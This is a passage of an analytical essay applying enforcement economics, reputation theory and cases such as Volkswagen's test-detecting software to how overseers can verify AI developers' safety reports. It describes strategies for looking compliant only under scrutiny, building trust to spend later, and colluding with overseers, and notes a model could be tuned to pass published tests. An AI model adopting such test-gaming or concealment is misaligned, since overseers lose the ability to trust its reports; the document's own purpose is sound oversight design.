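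Demotion is a weak threat because a firm that always complied would pay 200 in either group and so would not care which one it was in. Good standing has value in this model only because it lowers the expected penalty for violations. An overseer would have the same problem if it rewarded AI developers for clean reports only with fewer checks, since the reward for honesty would be a better opportunity to conceal something later. Good standing has to bring benefits that an honest developer also wants. In the example, the firm would comply in both groups if the bad group imposed an extra burden of about 533 per period even on compliant firms, which is more than two and a half times the cost of compliance.

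Harrington's model also depends on how much the regulator knows. It assumes identical firms with known compliance costs, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that its results may not hold when those costs are unknown. Inspectors' mistakes can also do damage. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1984 model with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. It reduces violations dramatically if inspectors never err, but if they sometimes condemn a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them all the time. *Regulatory dealing* gives a different explanation of the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. An outsider who saw an overseer ignore a violation could not easily tell which of these arrangements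 explained it, or whether the overseer had given up.

In the laboratory, people respond to Harrington's rules less sharply than the theory predicts. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) found that participants under these rules complied 12% of the time in the good group and 75% in the bad group. The paper also compared the rules with random auditing and with a scheme designed to need as few inspections as possible, which moves firms into the bad group at random, whatever they have done. Harrington's rules did well on compliance per inspection, while the minimum-inspection scheme needed slightly fewer inspections.

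Cason and Gangadharan's 114 participants, all Purdue undergraduates, made 61 choices each under seven combinations of costs and rules. With the numbers in the table and a compliance cost of 200, they complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% in the bad group, where the theory predicts 0% and 100%. Making return to the good group unlikely should have ended compliance in the bad group, but compliance fell only to 51%. Participants apparently noticed which choice paid better and made mistakes more often when the difference was small. Nobody complied every time out of principle or violated every time. The gap between the two groups was large in both experiments, so compliance under scrutiny is poor evidence that someone will comply without it.

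### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The best field evidence comes from US air pollution enforcement. The EPA and state agencies classify some polluters as "high priority violators", then inspect them more often and fine them more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011, after workers wrongly closed a valve and caused a leak containing benzene. When the refinery had a minor release in 2012, the regulator fined it twice as much as it had for similar releases before the leak. The refinery left the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

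To estimate what such escalation achieves, the three economists built a model of plants deciding when to invest, and fitted it to more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. In the simpler version of the model, being a high priority violator was as unwelcome to the average plant as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, on top of any fines it actually paid. The economists suggest that the status may hurt a plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. This burden falls on a plant even while it complies, and Harrington's bad group has no burden of this kind.

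Blundell and colleagues then simulated a regulator that fined all violators alike. In the published version (2020), pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Total fines would have to rise by 519%, to about six times their actual level, to keep damage where it was. In the working paper, making fines escalate even faster would have changed little.

No regulator has tried the alternatives, so these figures depend on the model correctly predicting how plants would react. Regulating plants is also easier than regulating AI, because inspectors can measure emissions and a plant can usually end its violations by buying equipment. The estimates are good evidence that a regulator can achieve much more with a limited amount of punishment by making it depend on a company's record, but they do not show how well this works when inspectors often miss violations.

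An overseer of AI developers may be able to check past conduct, whereas an air inspector usually cannot measure last year's emissions. If the law requires developers to keep test results and old versions of their models, an inspector who finds one concealment can search for earlier ones. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment from 1993 in which audits of past returns produced more compliance than audits of future returns. When only future returns faced extra audits, participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended.

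### Surprise inspections and announced ones

If a company knows the date of its next inspection, it can prepare for that day and relax afterwards. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this window dressing. In their model, a firm's profits depend on what the public believes about its quality. Quality changes only occasionally, and effort makes good quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, at a cost to the regulator.

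When the regulator mainly wants to motivate effort, it does best to make inspections equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one took place. If it inspects once a year on an announced date, the firm faces no immediate threat of inspection for most of the year. Inspecting with a probability of one in twelve each month takes about as many visits, but keeps the firm's risk the same every month. When the regulator mainly wants information, announced reviews are better. The regulator learns little by returning a week after an inspection, so it should wait until its knowledge is out of date.

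A regulator that wants both should give each firm a fixed "holiday" from inspections after each one. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool for random inspection. For AI, this would mean scheduled examinations of some major models and surprise checks in between. The holiday makes sense only if a developer's condition changes slowly. An overseer should keep it short if a company can train a new model, or find something alarming in an old one, within weeks of a clean inspection.

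All this assumes that the regulator will carry out the inspections it has promised. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies a regulator that cannot commit to doing so. It relies on reports from a company that always tells the truth in equilibrium, so it is tempted to skip inspections, which cost money and only confirm what it already knows. If inspections follow a known schedule, the company notices when one is missed, concludes that nobody is checking, and stops making an effort. Fear of that outcome keeps the regulator inspecting. If inspections are random, the company cannot tell whether the regulator skipped one or none was due. Predictable inspections are therefore best for such a regulator, although random ones would be cheaper if it could commit.

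The two results together suggest that an overseer should publish the number of inspections but keep their timing secret. Achim and Knoepfle propose a similar arrangement, in which one body plans the inspections and another carries them out, with records that outsiders can verify afterwards. They also found that isolated inspections work only if breaches last. As breaches become shorter, the cost of enforcing compliance on a predictable schedule grows without limit. A flaw in a model's weights will persist until an inspection, but a developer's decision to ignore a warning may leave nothing to inspect.

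### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

Burdens on disclosure encourage concealment, so an overseer may do better to set lower penalties for those who report themselves. Heyes names a 1994 article by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell as the standard reference on this approach. They argued that it saves the authorities the cost of finding offenders who come forward, and that it lets offenders who dislike risk exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

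The honesty condition determines how large the discount has to be. With g = 10, q = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and v = 4 as before, and a fine of 20 for a concealed problem, a developer that conceals the problem expects to lose 0.5 × (20 + 16) = 18. If the fine for a disclosed problem is also 20, the developer loses 30 by disclosing, so it conceals the problem. If that fine is 8, the developer loses 18 by disclosing and has no reason to conceal the problem.

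Under the lower fine, a developer has as much reason to be careful as before, because it still loses 18 if it causes a problem, whether or not it reports it. But the overseer now hears about every such problem instead of half of them. A full pardon would go too far, because the developer would lose only 10 from a problem it disclosed and would have less incentive to prevent one. Aviation regulators accept some of that risk when they let pilots report incidents in confidence.

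In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a company that breaks the rules might return to compliance before the next inspection, so it is tempted to delay reporting the violation. The best scheme therefore charges less for an early report than for a late one. It then imposes a steady fine, without inspections, until the company is compliant again. An AI developer that hopes to repair a flaw before anyone asks about it has the same reason to delay reporting it.

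None of these penalties applies to a developer that never looked for the problem. A developer may prefer not to run a test if concealing a bad result would be risky and disclosing it would hurt its interests. Leniency toward developers that disclose problems reduces this temptation, but an overseer may also need to specify which tests a developer must run.

### Employees as a source of detection

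An employee who reports a concealment raises q at little cost to the overseer, and can know about things that leave no trace outside the company. If n people know of a concealed finding, and each would report it independently with probability s, the chance that at least one does so is

q = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 5%, a secret shared by five people comes out 23% of the time. With twenty people the figure is 64%, just above the 62.5% needed in the earlier example when v is 4 and there is no fine. With a hundred it is over 99%. Legal protection or rewards for whistleblowers work by raising s. If s rose to 10%, q for a secret shared by five people would rise from 23% to 41%.

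The formula is too optimistic for large groups because colleagues do not decide independently. They face the same managers and the same confidentiality agreements, and each may wait for someone else to go first. In the German wiki incident, for example, outsiders exposed what some OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks. A company can also reduce n by telling fewer people.

Employees can be mistaken or have grudges, so the overseer still needs a way to check what they say. But checking a specific allegation takes far less work than searching a whole company for something that may not exist. A tip also gives the overseer a reason to inspect, whatever the developer's record. Outside auditors can also detect problems, although the company they examine often pays them.

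### A model of users who trust or check

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied similar reasoning to the people who use AI systems. They define trust as checking less often, which makes it measurable. In their model, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. A safe developer's payoff falls by 0.5 per round, and an unsafe developer risks a penalty. Either type gains 4 whenever the user adopts its system. Checking slightly reduces the user's payoff.

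Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others check every round and leave if they find the developer unsafe. A fourth kind checks until it has seen three safe rounds, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth checks until it has seen three unsafe rounds, then distrusts the developer and also checks only a quarter of the time. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies earn more.

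The model has three stable outcomes when the populations are very large. Users may avoid AI systems while developers are unsafe, they may adopt unsafe systems that are still of some use to them, or they may adopt safe systems without checking. The last outcome is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of being safe, because only the penalty restrains developers when users never check.

Checking can replace part of the penalty. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety, but developers still became safe when checking cost little. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled. When developers were safe, checking seemed wasteful and users stopped doing it. Developers then became unsafe, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Safety was less fragile in a second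 set of simulations, in which users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. With enough experimentation, 56% of developers remained safe even at a checking cost of 2.

The payoffs also show that few users need to check. With the penalty at 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 per round on average from one who checks at the start and leaves. If everyone adopts at first, a developer earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check. The rest benefit without the effort of checking, which is also why the number of checkers tends to fall. An overseer that checks on everyone's behalf would avoid this problem, as long as it kept checking when all seemed well.

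The model is not based on data from real users, and it makes checking much easier than it is in practice. Its users always learn whether the developer was safe when they check, but most users of a frontier model could not find this out with reasonable effort. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such differences in information and represent regulators only as a fixed penalty. Their developers are also simpler than Harrington's firms, because each is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. None can be safe for three rounds, wait for its users to check less, and then become unsafe.

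## What does a clean record prove?

An overseer that cannot check everything will often judge a developer by its past conduct. How much it can learn from a clean record depends on what a dishonest developer would have done in the same periods and how much of that would have been discovered.

### Ten clean periods

Suppose there are two types of developer. A committed developer always discloses what it finds, while a strategic one discloses only when doing so benefits it. The overseer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either type. It also thinks that a strategic developer conceals something in half of all periods and that a fifth of concealments are discovered. A strategic developer is then exposed in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of periods and looks clean in the other 90%, while a committed developer looks clean in every period.

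Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, compares how likely the evidence is under each possibility. A strategic developer has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of looking clean for ten periods in a row. The overseer's belief that the developer is committed therefore becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74

Ten clean periods raise the overseer's belief that the developer is honest only from 50% to about 74%. Reaching 95% would take 28 clean periods. If the developer is strategic, it has probably hidden four or five findings in the first ten.

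The result is very sensitive to the detection probability, q.

| Detection probability q | Belief after 10 clean periods | Belief after 30 clean periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 95% | over 99.9% |

These figures also assume that a strategic developer often has something to hide. If unwelcome findings turn up in only one period in five, and the developer conceals half of them, ten clean periods at q = 0.2 raise the belief to just 55%.

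Good incentives also make a record less informative, because a strategic developer that finds honesty worthwhile behaves just like a committed one. This does no harm as long as the incentives last. But an overseer that relaxes its checks because of a clean record may remove the incentive that kept the record clean.

The same problem arises when a strategic developer hides only the finding that would hurt it most. The overseer's belief that the developer is honest then stays at 50%, no matter how many honest reports about modest problems it receives. Suppose the overseer knows that strategic developers hide one finding in ten but wrongly assumes that every finding is equally likely to be hidden. Even if every concealment came to light, nine honest reports would raise its belief to 72% just before the tenth finding, which a strategic developer would hide.

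### Building trust in order to spend it

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took over radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. At first the Germans sent Moscow accurate information, some of it important, apparently so that Moscow would still trust the network when a false message would do the most damage.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a situation in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. The second party can show that it is reliable only through its actions. Sobel found that the second party benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and he described when it benefits from exploiting that reputation.

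A small example, loosely based on his theory, shows how the timing works. An adviser and a decision-maker meet twice. Each time, the truth is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. The decision-maker picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the distance between that number and the truth, multiplied by the stakes. Half of advisers always tell the truth, and the other half are hostile and want the decision-maker to lose as much as possible. The truth comes out after each decision, so a single lie exposes a hostile adviser.

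A hostile adviser lies at the second meeting if the decision-maker still trusts it, because it has no further use for that trust. At the first meeting it has to choose between lying now and saving its credibility. Let S be the stakes at the second meeting relative to the first, and let d be the chance, as the decision-maker sees it, that the first report is a lie. After a truthful first report, the decision-maker's belief that the adviser is honest is b = 0.5/(1 − d). A hostile adviser gets

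- (1 − d)² + S/4 if it lies at once, since the decision-maker then ignores it and picks one half
- d² + Sb² if it tells the truth first and lies later

In equilibrium, a hostile adviser gains as much by lying at once as by waiting to lie. If lying at once were better, all hostile advisers would do it, so a truthful first report would prove honesty and waiting would become the better plan. If waiting were better, they would all wait, so a truthful first report would prove nothing and waiting would build no trust.

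| Stakes at the second meeting (S) | Hostile advisers who lie at the first meeting | Belief in honesty after a truthful first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 15% | 54% |

When the second decision matters 20 times as much as the first, 85% of hostile advisers tell the truth the first time, so a truthful first report is very weak evidence that an adviser is honest. An overseer should therefore give a developer's past reports less weight when a much larger decision is coming, even though that is when the overseer will most want to rely on them.

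AI developers are not hostile in this sense. A developer wants to sell its models, and on many small matters it has no reason to mislead anyone, so its honesty about them is even weaker evidence that it will be honest about large ones. The early reports are still true, and an overseer can use them. Sobel argued that this justified long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since even a party with bad motives may give good service for a long time.

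### Honest mistakes as cover

In the adviser example, one lie ends the adviser's credibility because an honest adviser is never wrong, but real developers make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's theory to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. When a forecast fails, the public can't tell whether the forecaster lied or was simply wrong, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

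Suppose 5% of a committed developer's reports are wrong because its tests missed something, compared with 15% of a strategic developer's. If the overseer starts out 50% confident that a developer is committed, ten correct reports raise that confidence to 75%. If one of the ten is wrong, it ends at 48%. A strategic developer can lie, get caught, and recover most of its standing by reporting accurately for a while. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the bad adviser in Benabou and Laroque's model as alternating between building a reputation and exploiting it.

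Benabou and Laroque concluded that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed to keep market prices informative. These restrictions limit what an insider can gain from a lie. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that prevented developers from releasing a model based solely on their own safety report. This would reduce the concealment gain, g, without requiring the overseer to tell which errors were honest.

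### How long a reputation lasts

In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a much more encouraging result. A patient enough party can secure almost as much as it would if everyone knew it was committed to honesty, as long as others think there is even a small chance that it is. It can do this without being committed, by imitating a party that is.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates the result with the payoffs of the one-shot reporting game, in which disclosure earns the developer 2 if the overseer relies on it and 0 if not. If there is no doubt about types and δ is at least one half, the developer's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 (permanent distrust) to 2.

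Now suppose overseers think there is a 1% chance that the developer is committed, and learn after every period whether it concealed anything. An overseer imposes precautions only if it thinks the developer is more likely to conceal than to disclose. If the developer then discloses, the belief that it is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Six doublings take that belief from 1% to 64%, and the overseer relies on the reports once it is above one half. A developer that always discloses therefore faces at most six periods of distrust, and its average discounted payoff is at least 2δ⁶. That is 1.47 when δ is 0.95 and 1.88 when δ is 0.99, so permanent distrust is no longer an equilibrium for a patient developer.

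Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that the result still holds when overseers see only imperfect evidence. Suppose trouble appears in 5% of periods when a developer is honest and in 20% when it conceals. If the overseer has no doubt about the developer's type, Mailath's formula gives the developer a best payoff of 2 − 0.05/0.15, or about 1.67, because the overseer has to punish some false alarms. If there is a small chance that the developer is committed, a patient enough developer gets close to 2.

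This advantage does not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when monitoring is imperfect, overseers will almost surely learn eventually that a strategic developer is strategic. The more confident an overseer is that a developer is committed, the less each new piece of evidence changes its belief. In the example, one period of trouble would lower a belief of 50% to 20%, but a belief of 99% only to 96%. A developer with an excellent reputation can therefore conceal something occasionally with little damage to that reputation. But if it keeps doing so, trouble surfaces more often than it would for a committed developer, and a patient overseer eventually notices.

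Both results are correct. Several conditions determine which of them matters more for a given overseer:

- **Whether concealment always shows.** If every concealment comes to light at once, a reputation can last forever, because one lapse would destroy it.
- **How far ahead one looks.** Fudenberg and Levine's result concerns the developer's average payoff, calculated at the start. A very patient developer can do well on that measure even though its reputation eventually fails. The result of Cripps and colleagues concerns the distant future, with patience held fixed.
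- **Whether honesty pays in a single encounter.** A reputation for honesty can last if the developer would report honestly even without a future, for example because the legal penalty exceeds g.
- **Whether the evidence distinguishes the types at all.** Cripps and colleagues assume that, given enough observations, the overseer could identify the developer's conduct from how often trouble surfaces. If a certain kind of concealment never surfaces, the overseer never learns.
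- **Whether types can change.** Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the doubt about types.

New managers, new owners or a new source of funds could renew that doubt at an AI company. In the first example, a strategic developer looks clean in 90% of periods. If there is also a 5% chance each period that new management takes over, and it is equally likely to be of either type, the overseer's belief levels off at about 82%, however long the record stays clean. The remaining doubt helps keep the developer honest, because it still has to prove itself, but it also means the overseer can never rely fully on the developer's history.

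Fudenberg and Levine's result also applies most clearly when each overseer cares only about its current decision. That may describe an official with a short term, but it fits a permanent regulator less well. The theorem about impermanence gives no timescale. An overseer that receives two or three important reports a year might wait decades for the evidence to accumulate, by which time the managers and the technology would have changed.

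### Records that developers can edit

In the theory so far, a developer can influence what goes into its record but can't remove an entry afterwards. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, allows removal. The main example is an online seller who can pay a dissatisfied customer to delete a review, or threaten to sue. Honest sellers always supply good products and never erase anything. Opportunists can supply bad products and erase the reviews for less than a good product would have cost them. Buyers see the remaining reviews, but not how many were deleted or how long the seller has been in business.

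In this model, even a tiny chance that a seller is an opportunist can eliminate all the returns from a good reputation, if sellers are patient and stay in business long enough. Pei attributes this to two conflicting effects. An opportunist can always keep its current standing by cheating and erasing, so it will supply good products only if each new good review improves its standing quickly. Full trust therefore has to come after a fairly short record. But a short record might belong to an old opportunist that has erased a great deal, and this becomes more likely the longer sellers survive, so buyers want a long record before they trust anyone. When sellers last long enough, no record length satisfies both requirements, and most opportunists reveal themselves early and earn almost nothing.

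Pei cites a study of eBay in which 99.3% of reviews were positive, although a much larger share of customers had complained to customer service. A list of incidents that an AI developer compiles itself may be similarly incomplete. An overseer could reduce the problem by fixing the number of entries in advance. If a developer must file a result for every model and every scheduled test, even when a test finds nothing, the overseer can see when an entry is missing. The developer could still falsify an entry.

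### When honest reporting looks bad

Concern for reputation can also make an honest party less truthful. Morris gives the example of an investor whose financial adviser might secretly want to sell surplus stock of a risky asset. An honest adviser may think the asset is a good buy, but a dishonest one would recommend it too. In Morris's two-period model, recommending the asset therefore always lowers the adviser's reputation, even if the advice turns out to be right. An honest adviser who cares enough about whether the investor listens next time will advise against the asset whatever she believes.

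When that concern is strong enough, the adviser's words carry no information. An honest adviser can have this concern even if she shares the investor's aims exactly, because she wants to keep her influence so that she can give good advice later. Morris finds that reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the investor identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the case.

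*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which trying to look good destroys the entire value of the relationship. In its example, dishonest mechanics replace engines that only need a tune-up, so an honest mechanic who replaces an engine looks dishonest, even when the car needs a new one. To protect his reputation, he starts recommending tune-ups for every car. Customers realise that his advice no longer depends on what is wrong with the car, and they stop coming.

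*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) identifies two key conditions for this collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the mechanic could do to make a visit worthwhile must risk looking like the work of a bad mechanic.

An AI developer that discloses more incidents than its rivals has a similar problem. Suppose one company has ten serious incidents in a year, finds nine and discloses all nine. Another has thirty, also finds nine, and discloses three. Anyone who compares the published counts will conclude that the first company is three times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents. If customers and legislators judge companies this way, the first company has a reason to disclose less or search less thoroughly. OpenAI risked looking worse than its rivals in September 2026 when it published its six reports of misaligned behaviour.

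Ely and Välimäki showed that such losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. Unlike a customer who chooses a model once, a permanent regulator can keep listening to a developer that looks bad for long enough to learn more. This may not be enough to prevent the losses, because in Morris's model the investor is the same person in both periods and the honest adviser still distorts her advice.

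If the overseer knows how many tests each company ran, it can also compare incidents per test. It can also record who reported each problem first. In the example, if outsiders later uncovered five more of the second company's problems and one more of the first's, the first company would have been the first to report nine of its ten known incidents, and the second only three of its eight. That comparison would favour the more candid company.

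### Years of passed tests at Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limits for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, in official laboratory tests. The company had installed software that recognised a test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced their effect on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

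The test results regulators saw were real and accurate. But an honest manufacturer's cars and Volkswagen's cars both passed, so by Bayes' rule passing gave regulators no evidence about whether a manufacturer was honest, however many times they ran the same kind of test.

Outside researchers made the discovery. In 2013, a West Virginia University team working for the International Council on Clean Transportation drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The council, a research organisation, had expected to show how clean American diesels were. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. A few drives revealed excess emissions from the Volkswagens that years of laboratory tests had missed, because the software did not recognise the road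 conditions as a test.

Volkswagen then falsely blamed technical problems, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix them. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency withheld approval for the company's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. An overseer often cannot disprove an excuse directly, but it may be able to test a prediction that follows from it.

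The admission came more than a year after the researchers published their results in May 2014, and only when regulators were withholding something the company badly wanted. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. An AI overseer that relied on a fixed, published set of tests could make the same mistake as the vehicle regulators, because a developer could prepare a model for those tests without making it safer in use.

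### What makes a record informative

An overseer learns most from reports that a strategic developer would probably not have made. Suppose a developer discloses a serious flaw just before a profitable release, and the overseer thinks a strategic developer would have done so only one time in ten. The disclosure raises the overseer's belief that the developer is not strategic from 50% to 91%, a larger increase than ten clean periods produced in the first example.

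The admission counts for this much only if it is voluntary and hurts the developer. If a journalist already had the story, a strategic developer might disclose the flaw nine times in ten, and the belief rises only to 53%. A strategic developer might also make a damaging admission to build credibility for a larger deception later. The overseer should therefore compare how much the admission hurt the developer with how much the developer could gain from being believed next time.

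A record without any admissions is harder to interpret. There may have been no problems, the developer may have barely looked for them, or it may have hidden what it found. Details of the tests it ran help to distinguish concealment from the other two cases, especially if an outsider can repeat some of the tests.

Outside checks can make clean reports informative. If a strategic developer conceals half the time and a check finds whatever it has hidden, each report that passes a check doubles the odds that the developer is committed. Four such reports raise the overseer's belief in this from 50% to 94%. Without checks, if a fifth of concealments surface on their own, the overseer would need about 26 clean periods to become as confident.

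The overseer has to check reports on which a strategic developer would be tempted to lie. Confirming that a hundred reports about minor faults were accurate provides little evidence that the developer will be honest about a fault that could delay its most valuable model. The overseer should also choose which reports to check only after receiving them, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could be honest in those reports and conceal things in the rest.

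## When do overseers stop enforcing?

A developer has reason to fear discovery only if the overseer then does something about it. The honesty condition takes this for granted, because it assumes that a developer loses the overseer's trust as soon as a concealment comes to light. Suppose instead that the overseer withdraws its trust only with probability e. The condition becomes

g ≤ qeδv/(1 − δ)

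With g = 10, q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and v = 4, a developer that conceals a finding gains 10 and expects to lose 18 if the overseer always punishes the concealment it discovers. If the overseer punishes with probability e, the expected loss is 18e, so the developer has reason to be honest only if e is at least 56%. If the overseer lets half of known offenders off, the expected loss is 9, and the developer does better by concealing.

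### Why both sides prefer a fresh start

Suppose the two sides in the reporting game have agreed that trust will end for good if the developer conceals something even once, and the overseer then discovers that it has. Carrying out the threat would not undo the harm, and it would cut the overseer's payoff from 3 to 1 and the developer's from 2 to 1 in every later period. If the developer proposes that they forget the matter and return to honest reporting, both gain by agreeing. A developer that expects this is not deterred by the threat, because it loses nothing by getting caught.

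In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) doubted that people would carry out punishments that hurt both sides if they could talk first. They argued that players who believe cooperation is possible have no reason to give it up after one act of cheating, because the cheating does not make cooperation impossible.

A punishment can survive renegotiation if the punisher prefers to carry it out. Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where both would prefer another position that the same arrangement allows. In practice, punishing one player must leave the other at least as well off as before.

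The prisoner's dilemma allows punishments of this kind. In Farrell and Maskin's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets −1. The offender can then be punished by cooperating for one period while the victim cheats. The victim gets 3 in that period, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so has no reason to skip the punishment. The offender accepts it because cooperation resumes afterwards. With these payoffs, one period of punishment deters cheating if δ is at least one third, the same threshold as for a threat never to cooperate again.

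The reporting game has no equivalent. The overseer can get 3 only by relying on a developer that discloses, so every punishment leaves it worse off than normal. It would get only 2 by imposing precautions, even if the developer kept disclosing. Fully honest reporting therefore can't survive renegotiation in this game, however patient the two sides are. Farrell and Maskin's condition limits the overseer to an average of about 2.57, which is what it would get by relying on a developer known to hide one finding in seven. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof that the condition is sufficient and repaired it with slightly stricter requirements. The mistake doesn't affect the 2.57 limit, which relies only on the condition being necessary.

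An overseer can avoid this limit by choosing punishments that benefit it. Suppose a developer caught concealing something had to give the overseer deeper access, or run extra tests at its own expense, and this was worth more than 1 per period to the overseer. The overseer would then get more than 3 per period while the punishment lasted and would have no reason to end it early. Letting the overseer keep the fines it collects would have the same effect, but would also reward it for accusing innocent developers.

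Farrell and Maskin's model has only two players, but most overseers deal with several developers. In the reporting game with δ at 0.9, renewed trust in one offender is worth 18 to the overseer. If four other developers learned of the pardon and started concealing too, the overseer could lose 18 on each of them, or 72 in all. That risk makes a threat to punish more believable, but only if the other developers can see what the overseer does. An overseer that settles quietly with one company doesn't risk encouraging the others to conceal.

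### When the overseer needs the company

An overseer has more to lose by punishing a company that it depends on for something besides honest reports. An evaluator that works inside a company by permission may lose its access after a damaging finding. This concern is part of the dispute over METR's independence. Governments can depend on developers for warnings. Officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 from Anthropic and OpenAI, and might reasonably fear that a company they had punished for something else would tell them less about the next problem.

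Governments also want their own companies to succeed, for jobs, tax revenue and military strength. A delay that protects the public may set back a national goal, and political leaders can press a testing body to put that goal first. This is one reason White House influence on the US testing centre matters.

If companies can choose their overseer, strict enforcement may drive them to a more lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender that moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its existing regulators had increased their scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticised a risky type of mortgage. The same office oversaw Washington Mutual, a $300 billion bank whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation attributed the failure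 largely to delayed corrective action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by that office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

### Silence in return for favours

Repeated dealings make unwritten promises credible, including promises that harm the public. An official and a company can also form a relational contract in which the official keeps quiet after finding a concealed problem, the company returns the favour, and each can threaten to end the arrangement if the other stops doing its part.

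Suppose that an official's silence about a finding is worth s to the developer, and that reporting the finding would earn the official credit worth r. The developer promises a favour once the official has kept quiet. If the favour costs c, breaking the promise saves c now, but the official then reports everything, and the developer loses s − c in each later period. It keeps its promise only if c ≤ δ(s − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to c ≤ δs. If the favour is worth as much to the official as it costs the developer, collusion is possible whenever

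δs ≥ r

With s = 10 and r = 6, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.6. In the earlier example with g = 10, v = 4 and q = 0.5, honesty required a δ of at least 0.83. Any developer patient enough to report honestly would therefore also be patient enough to collude. The overseer's employer could prevent collusion by raising r above s, but silence about a valuable model could be worth far more to a developer than any bonus a government would pay.

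Tirole (1985) analysed collusion within organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind an influential 1986 article. In his model, an agent does the work, a supervisor observes something about how well the agent works, and a principal relies on the supervisor's reports. In AI oversight, the developer is the agent, the overseer is the supervisor and the public is the principal.

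If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. Hidden payments can give the supervisor a reason to lie. In Tirole's example, a supervisor samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces. The principal would like to pay the worker less when there are many faults, but the worker and supervisor can then both gain by reporting few faults and sharing the extra pay. If the principal observes only that the goods have arrived, the supervisor's reports become worthless, and the principal does better not to hire a supervisor. The result is less extreme if the principal eventually sees something related to quality, because it can then make the supervisor's pay depend on that.

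Tirole thought most hidden rewards were favours rather than money. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, or accept the blame for a government failure. The principal may even see these favours but be unable to prove what they were for, since the contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent.

The supervisor also has a long relationship with the principal, but Tirole argued that the agent can enforce its bargain with the supervisor much more easily than the principal can enforce honest reporting. A developer knows what it concealed and can tell whether an official kept quiet about it, while the public usually knows neither. He concluded that organisations may want to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, even though longer ones produce better information. He saw evidence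 of this in the use of consultants and in France's mobile corps of senior civil servants.

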